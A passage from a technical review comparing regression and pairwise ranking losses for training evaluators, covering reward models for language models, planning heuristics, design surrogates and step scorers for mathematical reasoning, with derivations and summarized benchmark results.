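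Lyu and colleagues varied each setting on five design tasks. Results were worse with a top fraction of 5%, which leaves few good designs to learn from. They were also slightly worse on most tasks when pairs of two top designs were left out. The margin had no clear effect, with 0.4 doing best, 0 second and 0.1 last. These differences are probably mostly noise, because a network can scale up its scores to satisfy any margin.

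Pairs with nearly equal labels need separate treatment because noise can easily reverse their order. Suppose each numerical label has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and all true gaps are equally plausible beforehand. A labelled difference of 2 then has the right sign 99.8% of the time, but a difference of 0.2 has the right sign only 61% of the time. Dropping near-ties, as Wang and colleagues did, removes many wrongly ordered pairs, but it also removes the evidence that some candidates are about equally good. Keeping the pair with a target of 0.61 instead of 1 preserves that evidence.

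Training on all the pairs in a large group takes relatively little extra computation, because running the network is the slow step and each candidate needs only one run if all its pairs are in the same batch. Nine answers need nine runs, whereas processing their 36 pairs separately would need 72. For a group of 1,000, the 499,500 subtractions are trivial, but holding 1,000 candidates in memory for one update may not be possible with a large language model. Training then has to use a random subset of the group in each batch.

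### How strongly each pair affects training

For a pair with score gap $d=s_w-s_l$, the derivative of the pairwise logistic loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\log\left(1+e^{-d}\right)=-\sigma(-d).$$

A training step pushes the better candidate's score up and the worse one's down, both with weight $\sigma(-d)$. This weight is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the wrong outcome. It is 0.88 when the score gap $d$ is −2, 0.5 at 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Misordered pairs get the most weight, but it never exceeds 1, which limits the damage from one mislabelled pair in a single step.

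Under MSE, the push on each candidate is proportional to $2(s_i-y_i)$. It has no upper limit and doesn't depend on the other candidates. Take evaluator B from the four-solution example, but suppose it scores solution 1 at 20 instead of 8:

| | True score | Evaluator's score | Push under MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 9 | 20 | 22 down |
| Solution 2 | 7 | 6.4 | 1.2 up |
| Solution 3 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.2 down |
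| Solution 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The largest correction by far goes to solution 1, which the evaluator already ranks first. The evaluator's only ranking mistake is swapping solutions 2 and 3, which gets about a tenth of the total correction. Under the pairwise logistic loss, that pair has a weight of 0.55, and the other five pairs have a combined weight of 0.02. Because a network computes all its scores with shared parameters, a large correction to solution 1 can also disturb the scores of other candidates.

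MSE has the advantage when the predicted scores are already right, because its gradient is then zero, while the pairwise loss keeps widening every gap. For example, solutions 2 and 3 have a true gap of 1, and at that gap the pairwise loss's weight is still 0.27.

### Gaps that grow without limit

The weight $\sigma(-d)$ is positive at every gap. If labellers always prefer the same candidate in a pair, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gap grows more slowly as it widens. If gradient descent could adjust the gap directly in small steps, going from 4 to 5 would take about 35 times as many steps as going from 0 to 1. The final gap therefore depends partly on the learning rate and how long training ran.

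Disagreement between labels stops the growth. Suppose 10% of the labels for a pair are flipped. The average loss is then

$$-0.9\log\sigma(d)-0.1\log\sigma(-d),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(d)-0.9$. This is zero when $\sigma(d)=0.9$, so the best gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=\ln 9\approx2.2$. In general, if the better candidate wins a share $p$ of the labels, the best gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Most preference data sets have only one label per pair, so no single pair has conflicting labels. The limit of 2.2 can still arise if the network can't distinguish similar pairs and so gives them all about the same gap. A network that can memorize individual pairs can widen every gap beyond this limit, including the gaps of pairs with flipped labels, where the wrong candidate ends up far ahead.

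### Pairs that look alike to the network

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, found that the size of an update depends on more than how wrong the evaluator is. In a typical reward model, the language model turns each answer into a vector $h$, its representation, and a last layer computes the score as $s=u\cdot h+b$. The gap is $d=u\cdot(h_w-h_l)$, and the chain rule gives

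$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=-\sigma(-d)\,(h_w-h_l).$$

The length of this gradient is $\sigma(-d)$ times $\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$, the distance between the two representations. Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form for the earlier layers, assuming that answers with similar representations also have similar derivatives. They also found that, among real preference pairs with nearly the same gap, the whole network's gradient grew with the distance.

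Suppose two misordered pairs each have a gap of −1, which gives them a weight of 0.73. If their distances are 10 and 0.5, their gradients on the last layer have lengths of 7.3 and 0.37. Even a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 2 and a distance of 10 has a gradient of length 1.2, more than three times that of the misordered pair with a distance of 0.5.

One of the paper's close pairs is two programs meant to find the largest prime factor of a non-prime number $n$. They differ by one letter. The correct program checks whether each divisor `j` is prime, while the other checks whether `n` is prime and so always returns 1. Such pairs are common in mathematics and programming, where a small mistake can make a solution wrong.

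Regression can also make only a small correction to the last layer when the representations $h_w$ and $h_l$ are close. If the better answer scores 0.6 too low and the worse one 0.6 too high, the two MSE corrections add up to $1.2\,(h_w-h_l)$.

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance:

$$L=-\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert+\epsilon}\,\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, $\mu$ is updated to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch average. This keeps the typical weight near 1 as representations change during training. Without the running average, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary loss. The training code treats the fraction as a fixed number when it computes gradients, so the network can't lower the loss just by moving representations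 apart.

The experiments used reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, two training sets of 80,000 pairs each, and RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. NormBT raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in the four combinations of model and data set, and accuracy on reasoning pairs by 3 to 8 points. In a repeat with five random seeds and half the data, the gain was 1.5 ± 0.6 points overall and 5.2 ± 2.1 on reasoning, where the theory predicts gains, with little change in the other categories.

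NormBT makes the lengths of the updates similar, but not their effects. A last-layer update of a given length along $h_w-h_l$ changes the gap in proportion to the distance between $h_w$ and $h_l$, so close pairs still separate more slowly. With the ordinary loss, the change grows with the square of the distance, so it differs by a factor of 400 between the two misordered pairs above.

Two answers can also have similar representations because they are equally good. The label is then nearly random, and NormBT amplifies that noise. Xie and colleagues used curated data with no identically rated pairs, and they warn that noisy data or near-duplicates may need careful handling. Removing near-duplicates before training with NormBT is probably wise.

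### Variants of the loss

Most variants change how strongly training widens or narrows a pair's score gap, given the gap's current size. In the table, positive numbers mean the gap widens and negative numbers mean it narrows.

| Loss | Formula | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | $\max(0,\,1-d)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
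| Margin of 2 inside the logistic | $-\log\sigma(d-2)$ | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Scaled by a strength of 2 | $-2\log\sigma(d)$ | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing, 10% | $-0.9\log\sigma(d)-0.1\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Tie | $-0.5\log\sigma(d)-0.5\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

The hinge loss for a pair is zero once its score gap reaches the margin, so training concentrates on pairs that are still misordered or too close. This suits uses that need only the order of the candidates, because the size of the gap doesn't reflect how often the labels are flipped. The best gap equals the margin whether 10% or 40% of a pair's labels are flipped, whereas with the logistic loss it would be 2.2 at 10% and 0.4 at 40%. A margin of zero is riskier still, because an evaluator that gives every candidate the same score then has zero loss.

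Two variants use the strength of a preference, which Wang and colleagues coded from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The first puts the strength inside the logistic as a margin, which trains the evaluator to leave wider gaps between the scores of candidates that differ more. This assumes that a strength of 3 corresponds to about 3 units of score. The second avoids that assumption by multiplying the loss by the strength, which is equivalent to including a "much better" pair three times. This gives strong preferences priority when the evaluator can't satisfy every label, but doesn't change the best gap for a pair considered alone. Multiplying the loss worked better than using a margin in Wang and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues computed strengths from differences in ratings and found no consistent benefit from either variant, possibly because those differences were noisy.

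Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong, which limits every gap to 2.2. This helps when gaps grow too wide and the labels are that noisy. But it applies the same limit to obvious factual errors and matters of taste, and it further shrinks the already small updates on close pairs. In Xie and colleagues' two tests of label smoothing, reasoning accuracy fell in one and rose slightly in the other.

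Soft labels set the limit separately for each pair by replacing 0.9 with the estimated probability that the preferred candidate is better. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes a reward model trained this way. Its most trusted pairs have a label of 0.999, which allows a gap of up to 6.9, and trusted ties have a label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. For other high-quality pairs, the developers took the label from the strength of human preferences or from several existing reward models. Soft labels suit data in which several people have labelled each pair, because the share of votes can serve as the label.

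An adaptive margin is an attempt to get strengths without paying for them. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained reward models for role-playing chatbots and computed the margin from the network's own text predictions:

$$m=\log P(\text{preferred answer})-\log P(\text{rejected answer})$$

The loss requires a wide gap when the network assigns a much higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. If the rejected answer has the higher probability, the margin is negative and the loss requires a smaller gap, because the label may be wrong. A second loss term trains the network to keep generating preferred answers well, so that its probabilities stay informative. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss in ranking preferences.

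This approach has two weaknesses. It loosens the requirement on pairs that the network ranks differently from people, including the ones most important for its training. It also sums log-probabilities over all the words in an answer, so a long rejected answer produces a large margin just because it is long. Averaging over the words would avoid this.

The last variant adds a ranking loss to a regression loss, so that the labels fix the offset and scale while the pairs put extra weight on order. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *MSTRIQ*, used it to predict how people rate the quality of photographs, with this penalty on a misordered or narrowly ordered pair:

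$$L=\text{regression loss}+\text{average of }e^{-(s_w-s_l)}$$

| Loss | Linear correlation with human ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.951 | 0.940 |
| Ranking | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| Both | 0.954 | 0.946 |

Each loss did better on the measure closest to what it optimizes, and their sum did best on both, though the differences are very small. The exponential penalty grows much faster than the logistic one as the score gap in a misordered pair widens. A gap of 5 gives a loss of 148 instead of 5, so a few bad labels could dominate training if the scores cover a wide range.

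The two losses can also be used in sequence. Wang and colleagues got their best reward model by training first on helpfulness ratings with MSE and then on preferences with the scaled loss. They suggest that the first stage gives a better starting point, since an untrained scoring layer starts pairwise training with a high loss.

### Overfitting

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data. With nine answers, each answer appeared in eight comparisons scattered across batches, so one pass trained the model on it up to eight times.

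Putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch meant that each answer contributed to only one update. Accuracy and loss on held-out data both improved greatly, and training took much less compute.

They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons. Lambert explains that prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate the loss. A prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. Equal weighting arguably gives too little weight to prompts with more answers, because nine answers contain eight independent differences and four contain three. Dividing by the number of answers instead would weight the two prompts 8 to 3.

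Many developers train reward models for only one epoch, or one full pass through the data. *Command A* reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" in a second epoch on the same data. Its developers instead trained in two stages on different data, with one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs followed by about 350,000 high-quality ones. *RLBFF* (2025) also uses one epoch for its Bradley-Terry model and describes overfitting after that as a known problem.

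Other evidence on training for more than one epoch is less clear. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, tried one, two and three epochs with two base models. A second epoch improved accuracy in some configurations, but a third brought no strong benefit in any. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall significantly even after five epochs.

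Part of the disagreement may come from people measuring different things. Suppose the evaluator scores the worse answer in a held-out pair 2 points above the better one after one epoch, and 8 points above it after three. Accuracy is the same, but the loss on that pair rises from 2.1 to 8.0. If the scores will only be used to rank answers, held-out accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for when to stop training. If the sizes of the gaps matter, as they do when training a policy, held-out loss is safer.

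Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the problem to items that labellers rarely compare. In their example, candidate 1 has a true score of 1, and candidates 2 and 3 both have a true score of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between candidates 1 and 2, but only one between candidates 1 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, candidate 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the loss is lowest when candidate 3 scores infinitely higher than candidate 1, and a policy trained on those scores would always choose candidate 3.

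Stopping early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues show that, if all scores start equal, one gradient step changes each score in proportion to the candidate's wins minus its losses. If candidate 1 wins 731 of its comparisons with candidate 2, and candidate 3 wins its only comparison, the changes are in proportion to 461, −462 and 1. Candidate 1 then has the highest score by a wide margin, and candidate 3's score has barely changed.

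These scores are still poor estimates of quality, because candidates 2 and 3 are equally good but score very differently. A candidate that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons would also outscore one that wins 90 of 100, because its wins exceed its losses by 200 rather than 80. Training for one epoch takes many steps rather than one, but some of this preference for frequently compared candidates may remain.

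As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues soften the labels during training. After each epoch, they replace every label with a weighted average of its old value and the evaluator's current prediction. The gap for a frequent pair reaches roughly the right size before its labels change much, while the label for a rare pair drifts towards 0.5 before its gap has grown. In tests with reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, the held-out loss began rising after one or two epochs of ordinary training but kept falling with softened labels. Training still has to stop at the right time. Their analysis shows that the gap for a pair with mixed outcomes eventually settles at zero, which erases what the evaluator learned.

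In language model data, almost every answer is rare, so it matters which pairs a reward model memorizes. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model separately on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them. They measured memorization of a pair as the difference in the model's average confidence in the right order between training runs that included the pair and runs that didn't.

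Memorization was strongest for pairs where people had rated one answer far above the other. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model should handle obvious cases without memorizing them and save its capacity for difficult ones. The training loss on one of their two data sets used the rating difference, which may have contributed to the effect, but the same pattern appeared on the other data set. Representation distance might partly explain this, since answers of very different quality probably also have more distant representations in the network and so get larger updates.

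The reward models also learned to recognize which language model had written an answer. In one data set with answers from 21 models, they favoured answers from the models that people usually preferred, then memorized the exceptions. Pairing answers from the same model removes this shortcut. It also matches best-of-N and RLHF, where all the competing answers come from one model.

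## Results in search, design and step-by-step reasoning

A direct way to compare the two losses is to train the same network with each and compare the results when both versions guide the same search. Researchers have run such tests on planning problems, engineering designs and mathematical reasoning. Ranking usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but most of the experiments changed something besides the loss.

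### Planning

Chrestien and colleagues tested heuristics on eight kinds of planning problem. Three take place on a grid: sliding-tile puzzles, mazes with teleports, and Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The other five are standard planning benchmarks, such as Elevators, in which passengers must be moved between floors. Within each domain, they trained every heuristic on the same solved problems and gave every search the same time limit.

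The grid heuristics also had to handle harder problems than the ones they learned from. For Sokoban, the network trained on 20,000 puzzles with three boxes, and the test puzzles had up to seven. Here are some of the results with A* search:

| Share of test problems solved | Regression | Ranking, solution path only | Ranking, path and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 36% | 75% | 91% |
| Spanner | 84% | 100% | 100% |
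| Ferry | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Sokoban, 3 boxes | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Maze, 60×60 | 32% | 35% | 49% |
| Sliding puzzle, 7×7 | 32% | 36% | 39% |

The last column is the ranking loss for A* described earlier. It beats regression in every row, but it also learns from neighbouring states off the solution path, which the regression loss never uses. The middle column is a control that uses only the states that regression saw. Its loss for each move along the solution path is

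$$\log\left(1+e^{h_{\text{next}}-h_{\text{current}}}\right),$$

which trains the heuristic to fall with every step towards the goal, without specifying by how much.

The control, which uses no extra states, achieves most of the full ranking loss's improvement over regression on the five planning benchmarks, but only about a third of it on the grid puzzles. The average share of planning problems solved is 79% with regression, 93% with the control and 96% with the full ranking loss. On the grid puzzles, the averages are 63%, 66% and 72%. One possible reason for the difference is that the planning benchmarks had between 24 and 366 training problems each, while each grid puzzle had 20,000. But the two groups also used different networks and time limits.

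The control is imperfect because it ignores path costs and compares consecutive states on the solution path, which never compete in the search queue. The remaining gain could come from the extra states or from comparing the states that A* has to choose between.

A loss from earlier work helps to separate these explanations. It also uses the neighbouring states, but requires each estimate on the path to lie between the true remaining cost and twice that cost, and at least one neighbour to have an estimate lower by 1. A* solved 72% of problems on average with this loss, compared with 68% with regression and 80% with the full ranking loss, so seeing more states evidently wasn't enough by itself to match the full ranking loss.

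The neighbours can matter a lot in Sokoban because pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the true remaining cost is infinite. Regression can't fit an infinite target, and substituting a very large number can destabilize training. A ranking loss only requires the model to score the unsolvable position as worse than the one on the solution path. The regression heuristic in this experiment had no unsolvable positions in its training data, so it had no examples from which to learn to avoid them.

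A* can lack guidance even when its heuristic gives the exact remaining cost. For example, an agent might have to cross a 5×5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only left or down. All 70 routes take eight moves, so with an exact heuristic $g+h$ equals 8 in every cell. Depending on how A* breaks ties, it might explore cells on many routes before completing one. Chrestien and colleagues used the ranking loss to train a table of 25 heuristic values on a single route. The learned values lead A* straight along that route, even though some are close to −192 and 192 and the true remaining costs run from 0 to 8.

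#### A* and greedy search

The choice of search changes the size of the advantage. The following averages cover all 16 test sets, counting each puzzle size separately:

| Training loss | Solved with A* | Solved with greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| Estimates kept between one and two times the true cost | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Ranking, solution path only | 74.2% | 74.2% |
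| Ranking for greedy search | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Ranking for A* | 79.6% | 77.6% |

Elevators is the extreme case. The regression heuristic solved 36% of the problems with A* but 76% with greedy search, so changing the search closed 40 points of its 55-percentage-point gap with ranking. On the problems that every version solved, its plans were about equally long with either search (17.9 and 18.0 moves). But on N-Puzzle, a version of the sliding-tile puzzle, greedy search raised the average length of the regression heuristic's solutions from 17.5 to 35.1 moves.

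A heuristic trained for greedy search solved fewer problems when used with A*, as expected, because its outputs have no units. In the largest mazes, it solved 48% of problems with greedy search but 37% with A*, compared with 49% for a heuristic trained for A*. On Spanner, its success rate fell from 100% to 89%. Using a heuristic trained for A* in greedy search did little harm on average. This is consistent with the proof that a perfect ranking for A* is also perfect for greedy search when every move has the same cost.

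More surprisingly, the heuristic trained for greedy search still beat regression in A* on all 16 test sets. Regression predicts costs in the right units, but that advantage did not make up for its errors on states unlike any in the training data.

In Chrestien and colleagues' experiments, ranking losses matched to the search algorithm beat regression in 28 of 32 comparisons and tied in the other four. The results contain one exception to their claim that ranking losses are "always better" than regression. With greedy search, the heuristic trained with the ranking loss for A* solved 98% of the Ferry problems, while the regression heuristic solved 100%. The difference is about one failure, since the test set had 12 problems and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

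The largest gain, from 36% to 91% on Elevators, is also less precise than it looks, because there were only 20 test problems. The percentages correspond to about 7 and 18 solved problems. The gain is still far larger than the standard deviations across repeats, which were 6 and 2 percentage points.

The loss that led to more solved problems did not always lead to shorter solutions. With A*, solutions on N-Puzzle averaged 19.2 moves with ranking and 17.5 with regression, while those on Elevators averaged 16.1 with ranking and 17.9 with regression.

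### Designs based on past tests

A search can recover from an evaluator's errors more easily in planning than in engineering design, because a planning search can continue until it reaches the goal. A design search uses only the surrogate's scores, and the designs are tested only at the end. Design-Bench, a standard benchmark for this problem, makes the task harder by training the surrogate on only the worse part of a known data set. Each method then proposes 128 designs, and its result is the true score of the best one, scaled so that the worst and best designs in the full data set score 0 and 1.

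Tan and colleagues used five of the benchmark's tasks, which involve designing the bodies of two walking robots (Ant and D'Kitty), a superconducting material, and DNA sequences of length 8 and 10 that bind strongly to a protein (TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10). Their ranking method had the best average rank of the 22 methods they compared. On Ant it scored 0.949, while ordinary gradient ascent on a surrogate trained with MSE scored 0.273.

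Very little of that difference comes from the loss. When Tan and colleagues used MSE in their own training and search procedure, it scored 0.933 on Ant. Replacing MSE with their best ranking loss in the ordinary gradient-ascent method raised the score only from 0.273 to 0.280. Their procedure trains on random lists of 1,000 designs and rescales the surrogate's output before the search, but neither feature alone explains the difference. The MSE version still scored 0.928 without the lists and 0.913 without the rescaling. Some other difference between the two implementations must account for most of the gap.

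#### Ten losses in one procedure

A fairer comparison comes from an appendix in which Tan and colleagues trained surrogates with ten different losses in the same procedure. These are the results for MSE, the pairwise logistic loss and the two best ranking losses, with standard deviations over eight runs:

| Loss | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Average rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
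| MSE | 0.933 ± 0.032 | 0.957 ± 0.013 | 0.507 ± 0.028 | 0.962 ± 0.031 | 0.674 ± 0.044 | 3.9 |
| Pairwise logistic (RankNet) | 0.921 ± 0.033 | 0.955 ± 0.008 | 0.510 ± 0.032 | 0.962 ± 0.030 | 0.676 ± 0.037 | 4.4 |
| RankCosine | 0.940 ± 0.028 | 0.951 ± 0.017 | 0.514 ± 0.026 | 0.982 ± 0.012 | 0.675 ± 0.049 | 3.2 |
| ListNet | 0.949 ± 0.025 | 0.962 ± 0.015 | 0.517 ± 0.029 | 0.981 ± 0.012 | 0.670 ± 0.035 | 2.0 |

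The pairwise logistic loss did no better than MSE. The other six losses, four of which are also ranking losses, had worse average ranks than both. So this experiment doesn't show that ranking losses generally beat regression losses, even though the best loss was a ranking loss.

ListNet and RankCosine both use the sizes of the labels, unlike the pairwise logistic loss. ListNet turns a list of labels into probabilities that add up to 1, does the same with the scores, and penalizes the mismatch. With labels $y_i$ and scores $s_i$ for a list of $m$ designs, the loss is

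$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

For a list of two designs, the ListNet loss reduces to the pairwise logistic loss with a soft label of $\sigma(y_1-y_2)$. This target is near 1 when $y_1$ is much larger than $y_2$ and near 0.5 when the two are close. ListNet therefore ignores a constant added to every label but still uses the size of the differences between labels.

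RankCosine is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vector of labels and the vector of scores. It depends on the relative sizes of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. Tan and colleagues classify it as a pairwise loss, although it contains no comparison of which design is better.

If these small differences are real, they favour ignoring the offset or the scale while keeping some information about how much better one design is than another. This agrees with the theory, which supports removing offsets more strongly than it supports discarding gap sizes.

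#### Changing the loss in other methods

Tan and colleagues also replaced MSE with ListNet in nine existing methods on the same five tasks, which gave 45 comparisons. They again rescaled the ranking model's output so each search could keep its usual settings. Scores were higher with ListNet in 37 comparisons, the same in six and lower in two.

The median improvement was 1.7%, which is often smaller than the variation between runs. The largest was 33%, for a Bayesian optimization method on the superconductor task. Few of the improvements would be convincing alone, but such a lopsided count is hard to explain by chance. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the nine methods share five data sets and several use similar surrogates.

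Tan and colleagues suggest that robustness to outliers is one reason to prefer ranking losses. In their example, they fit a straight line to four points: (1, 1), (1.9, 3.7), (2.1, 4.5) and an outlier at (2, −12). The true function is increasing, but the line trained with MSE slopes down, while the line trained with RankCosine slopes up.

RankCosine can't have caused the upward slope. The least-squares line is also the straight line whose predictions make the smallest angle with the labels, so a line that minimizes RankCosine must slope the same way as the MSE line. Tan and colleagues trained their RankCosine line for 1,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, which lets the slope change by only about 1, so the final slope probably still depended on its starting value.

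The pairwise logistic loss gives an upward slope here. The outlier has the lower label in three comparisons, and the loss is the same whether that label is −12 or −1,200. This supports the general argument about outliers, but the pairwise logistic loss did not beat MSE on Design-Bench.

#### Designs far from the data

The distribution-aware scheme of Lyu and colleagues, which mostly pairs top designs with worse ones, scored slightly higher than RankCosine on four of the five Design-Bench tasks:

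| | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankCosine | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.514 | 0.982 | 0.675 |
| Distribution-aware pairs | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |

Lyu and colleagues' method had the best average rank of seven methods, but the comparison left out ListNet. They chose RankCosine to represent the earlier work because their own loss is pairwise. ListNet's published scores are higher than their method's on Ant, D'Kitty and the superconductor task. Their method also differs from RankCosine in both its loss and its choice of pairs, so the results can't show which difference helped.

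One experiment examined the ranking errors more closely on the Branin function, a two-variable test function with three equally high peaks. The surrogates were trained on the worst 60% of sampled points. The MSE surrogate flattened the landscape and missed one peak, while the distribution-aware surrogate recovered all three.

Lyu and colleagues then measured how often each surrogate failed to rank a near-optimal point above a worse one, gradually including points further from the training data. The distribution-aware surrogate made fewer errors than the RankCosine and MSE surrogates at every distance. But errors became more common with distance under all three losses, as the paper's theory predicts. Branin is smooth and has only two variables, so recovering a missing peak is much easier there than in the 60-dimensional Ant task.

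### Steps in a mathematical solution

An evaluator for mathematical reasoning can get new labels whenever a program can check the final answer, unlike a surrogate trained on a fixed set of tests. The difficulty is deciding how much credit each step deserves. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two losses on this problem in *rStar-Math*, using small language models guided by a tree search.

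The search produces the labels as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidates for the next step, each with a piece of Python code. The search keeps the candidates whose code runs.
2. The search repeatedly picks a path through the candidates and continues it to a final answer.
3. Every step on the path gains a point if the answer is correct and loses a point if it is wrong.
4. A step's value is its total divided by the number of times the search visited it.

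These values are noisy because the search visits most steps only a few times. A step on four paths, three of them successful, has a value of $(3-1)/4=0.5$. If one of those three had failed instead, the value would be 0. A correct step can also get a low value because the model made mistakes later.

Guan and colleagues argue that such values are too imprecise to show which of several correct steps is best, but reliable enough to separate good steps from bad ones. At each point in a solution, they select the two candidates with the highest values and the two with the lowest. The high-value steps must lead to a correct final answer and the low-value steps to a wrong one. This gives four pairs with the same preceding steps for the pairwise logistic loss. For the final step, they pair whole solutions instead, because solutions with identical earlier steps rarely end in different answers.

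For comparison, a second evaluator was trained on the same problems to predict the values using mean squared error (MSE) as the loss. Both evaluators guided the same language model and the same type of search. A third evaluator scored only complete solutions and selected the best of several.

| Share of problems solved | Complete solutions only, pairwise loss | Steps, MSE | Steps, pairwise loss |
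|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1% | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| College Math | 55.5% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |

The pairwise loss did better than MSE on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is one problem out of 30 on AIME and six out of 500 on MATH. The consistency across benchmarks makes a small real advantage plausible, but Guan and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs. The small test by Lee and colleagues on steps in competition problems also favored the pairwise loss, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

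Scoring individual steps during the search helped much more than changing the loss. On MATH, switching from scoring complete solutions to scoring steps with MSE added 5.6 points, and replacing MSE with the pairwise loss added another 1.2. The first change also replaced best-of-N with a tree search, so its gain combines the effects of better feedback and a better search.

The comparison between the two step evaluators also changes more than the loss. Constructing the pairs involves using the final answer to confirm that a high-value step is good and a low-value step is bad, and it discards the differences between two good steps. Training on the same selected steps with labels of 1 for good and −1 for bad would have been a useful control. If that performed as well as the pairwise loss, the benefit would come from simplifying the noisy values, which doesn't require pairs.

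One reason to expect the two to be similar is that the evaluator's last layer limits its scores to between −1 and 1. The largest possible score gap is 2, reached only when the better step scores 1 and the worse step scores −1. The pairwise loss therefore pushes scores towards the same two values that the control would use as labels.

This limit also helps explain how the evaluator could work in a search that needs more than order. When choosing a step, the search adds a bonus for rarely visited candidates:

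$$\text{average value of the step}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{visits to the previous step})}{\text{visits to this step}}}$$

Scaling up all the values would reduce the bonus's influence, so the scale matters here as it does in A*. The pairwise loss alone could let the scale and offset drift. The bounds limit both, but they don't guarantee that a value of 0.5 means the same thing throughout the search.

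### Speech recordings and kernel methods

Results from other kinds of evaluator are similarly mixed. Lee and colleagues cite two studies. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on pairs ordered speech recordings by quality more accurately than models trained by regression on the scores. Pahikkala and colleagues (2013) found that either approach could do better, depending on the kernel, which measures how similar two examples are.

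When it is this hard to predict which loss will work better, a combined loss is a reasonable hedge, as it was in the photograph-quality test and in the simulations by Lee and colleagues.

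## Results in reward models for language models

Regression and Bradley-Terry losses can rarely be compared on the same data in reward modeling, because developers usually buy either ratings or comparisons. Published models trained with different losses have therefore normally also learned from different prompts, answers and annotators, so their accuracies are a poor guide to which loss is better. Researchers with path costs or laboratory measurements can test both losses on the same data, since they can train on the numbers directly or record which of two is higher.

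Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. Both models should learn from the same prompts and answers, people should give each kind of label directly, and the labels should be good enough to reveal a difference. As an example of poor labels, they cite a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that scored below 55% on RewardBench's harder chat pairs after training on either of two popular preference data sets. Guessing gives 50%, so almost any two losses would produce similar scores on such data. As far as they knew, no public data met all three conditions until they added preferences to HelpSteer2, their earlier collection of rated answers.

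### One 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on the ratings alone, on the preferences alone, and on both in sequence. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each version ranked correctly. The overall score is the mean of the four categories.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
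| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, preference strength as margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by preference strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
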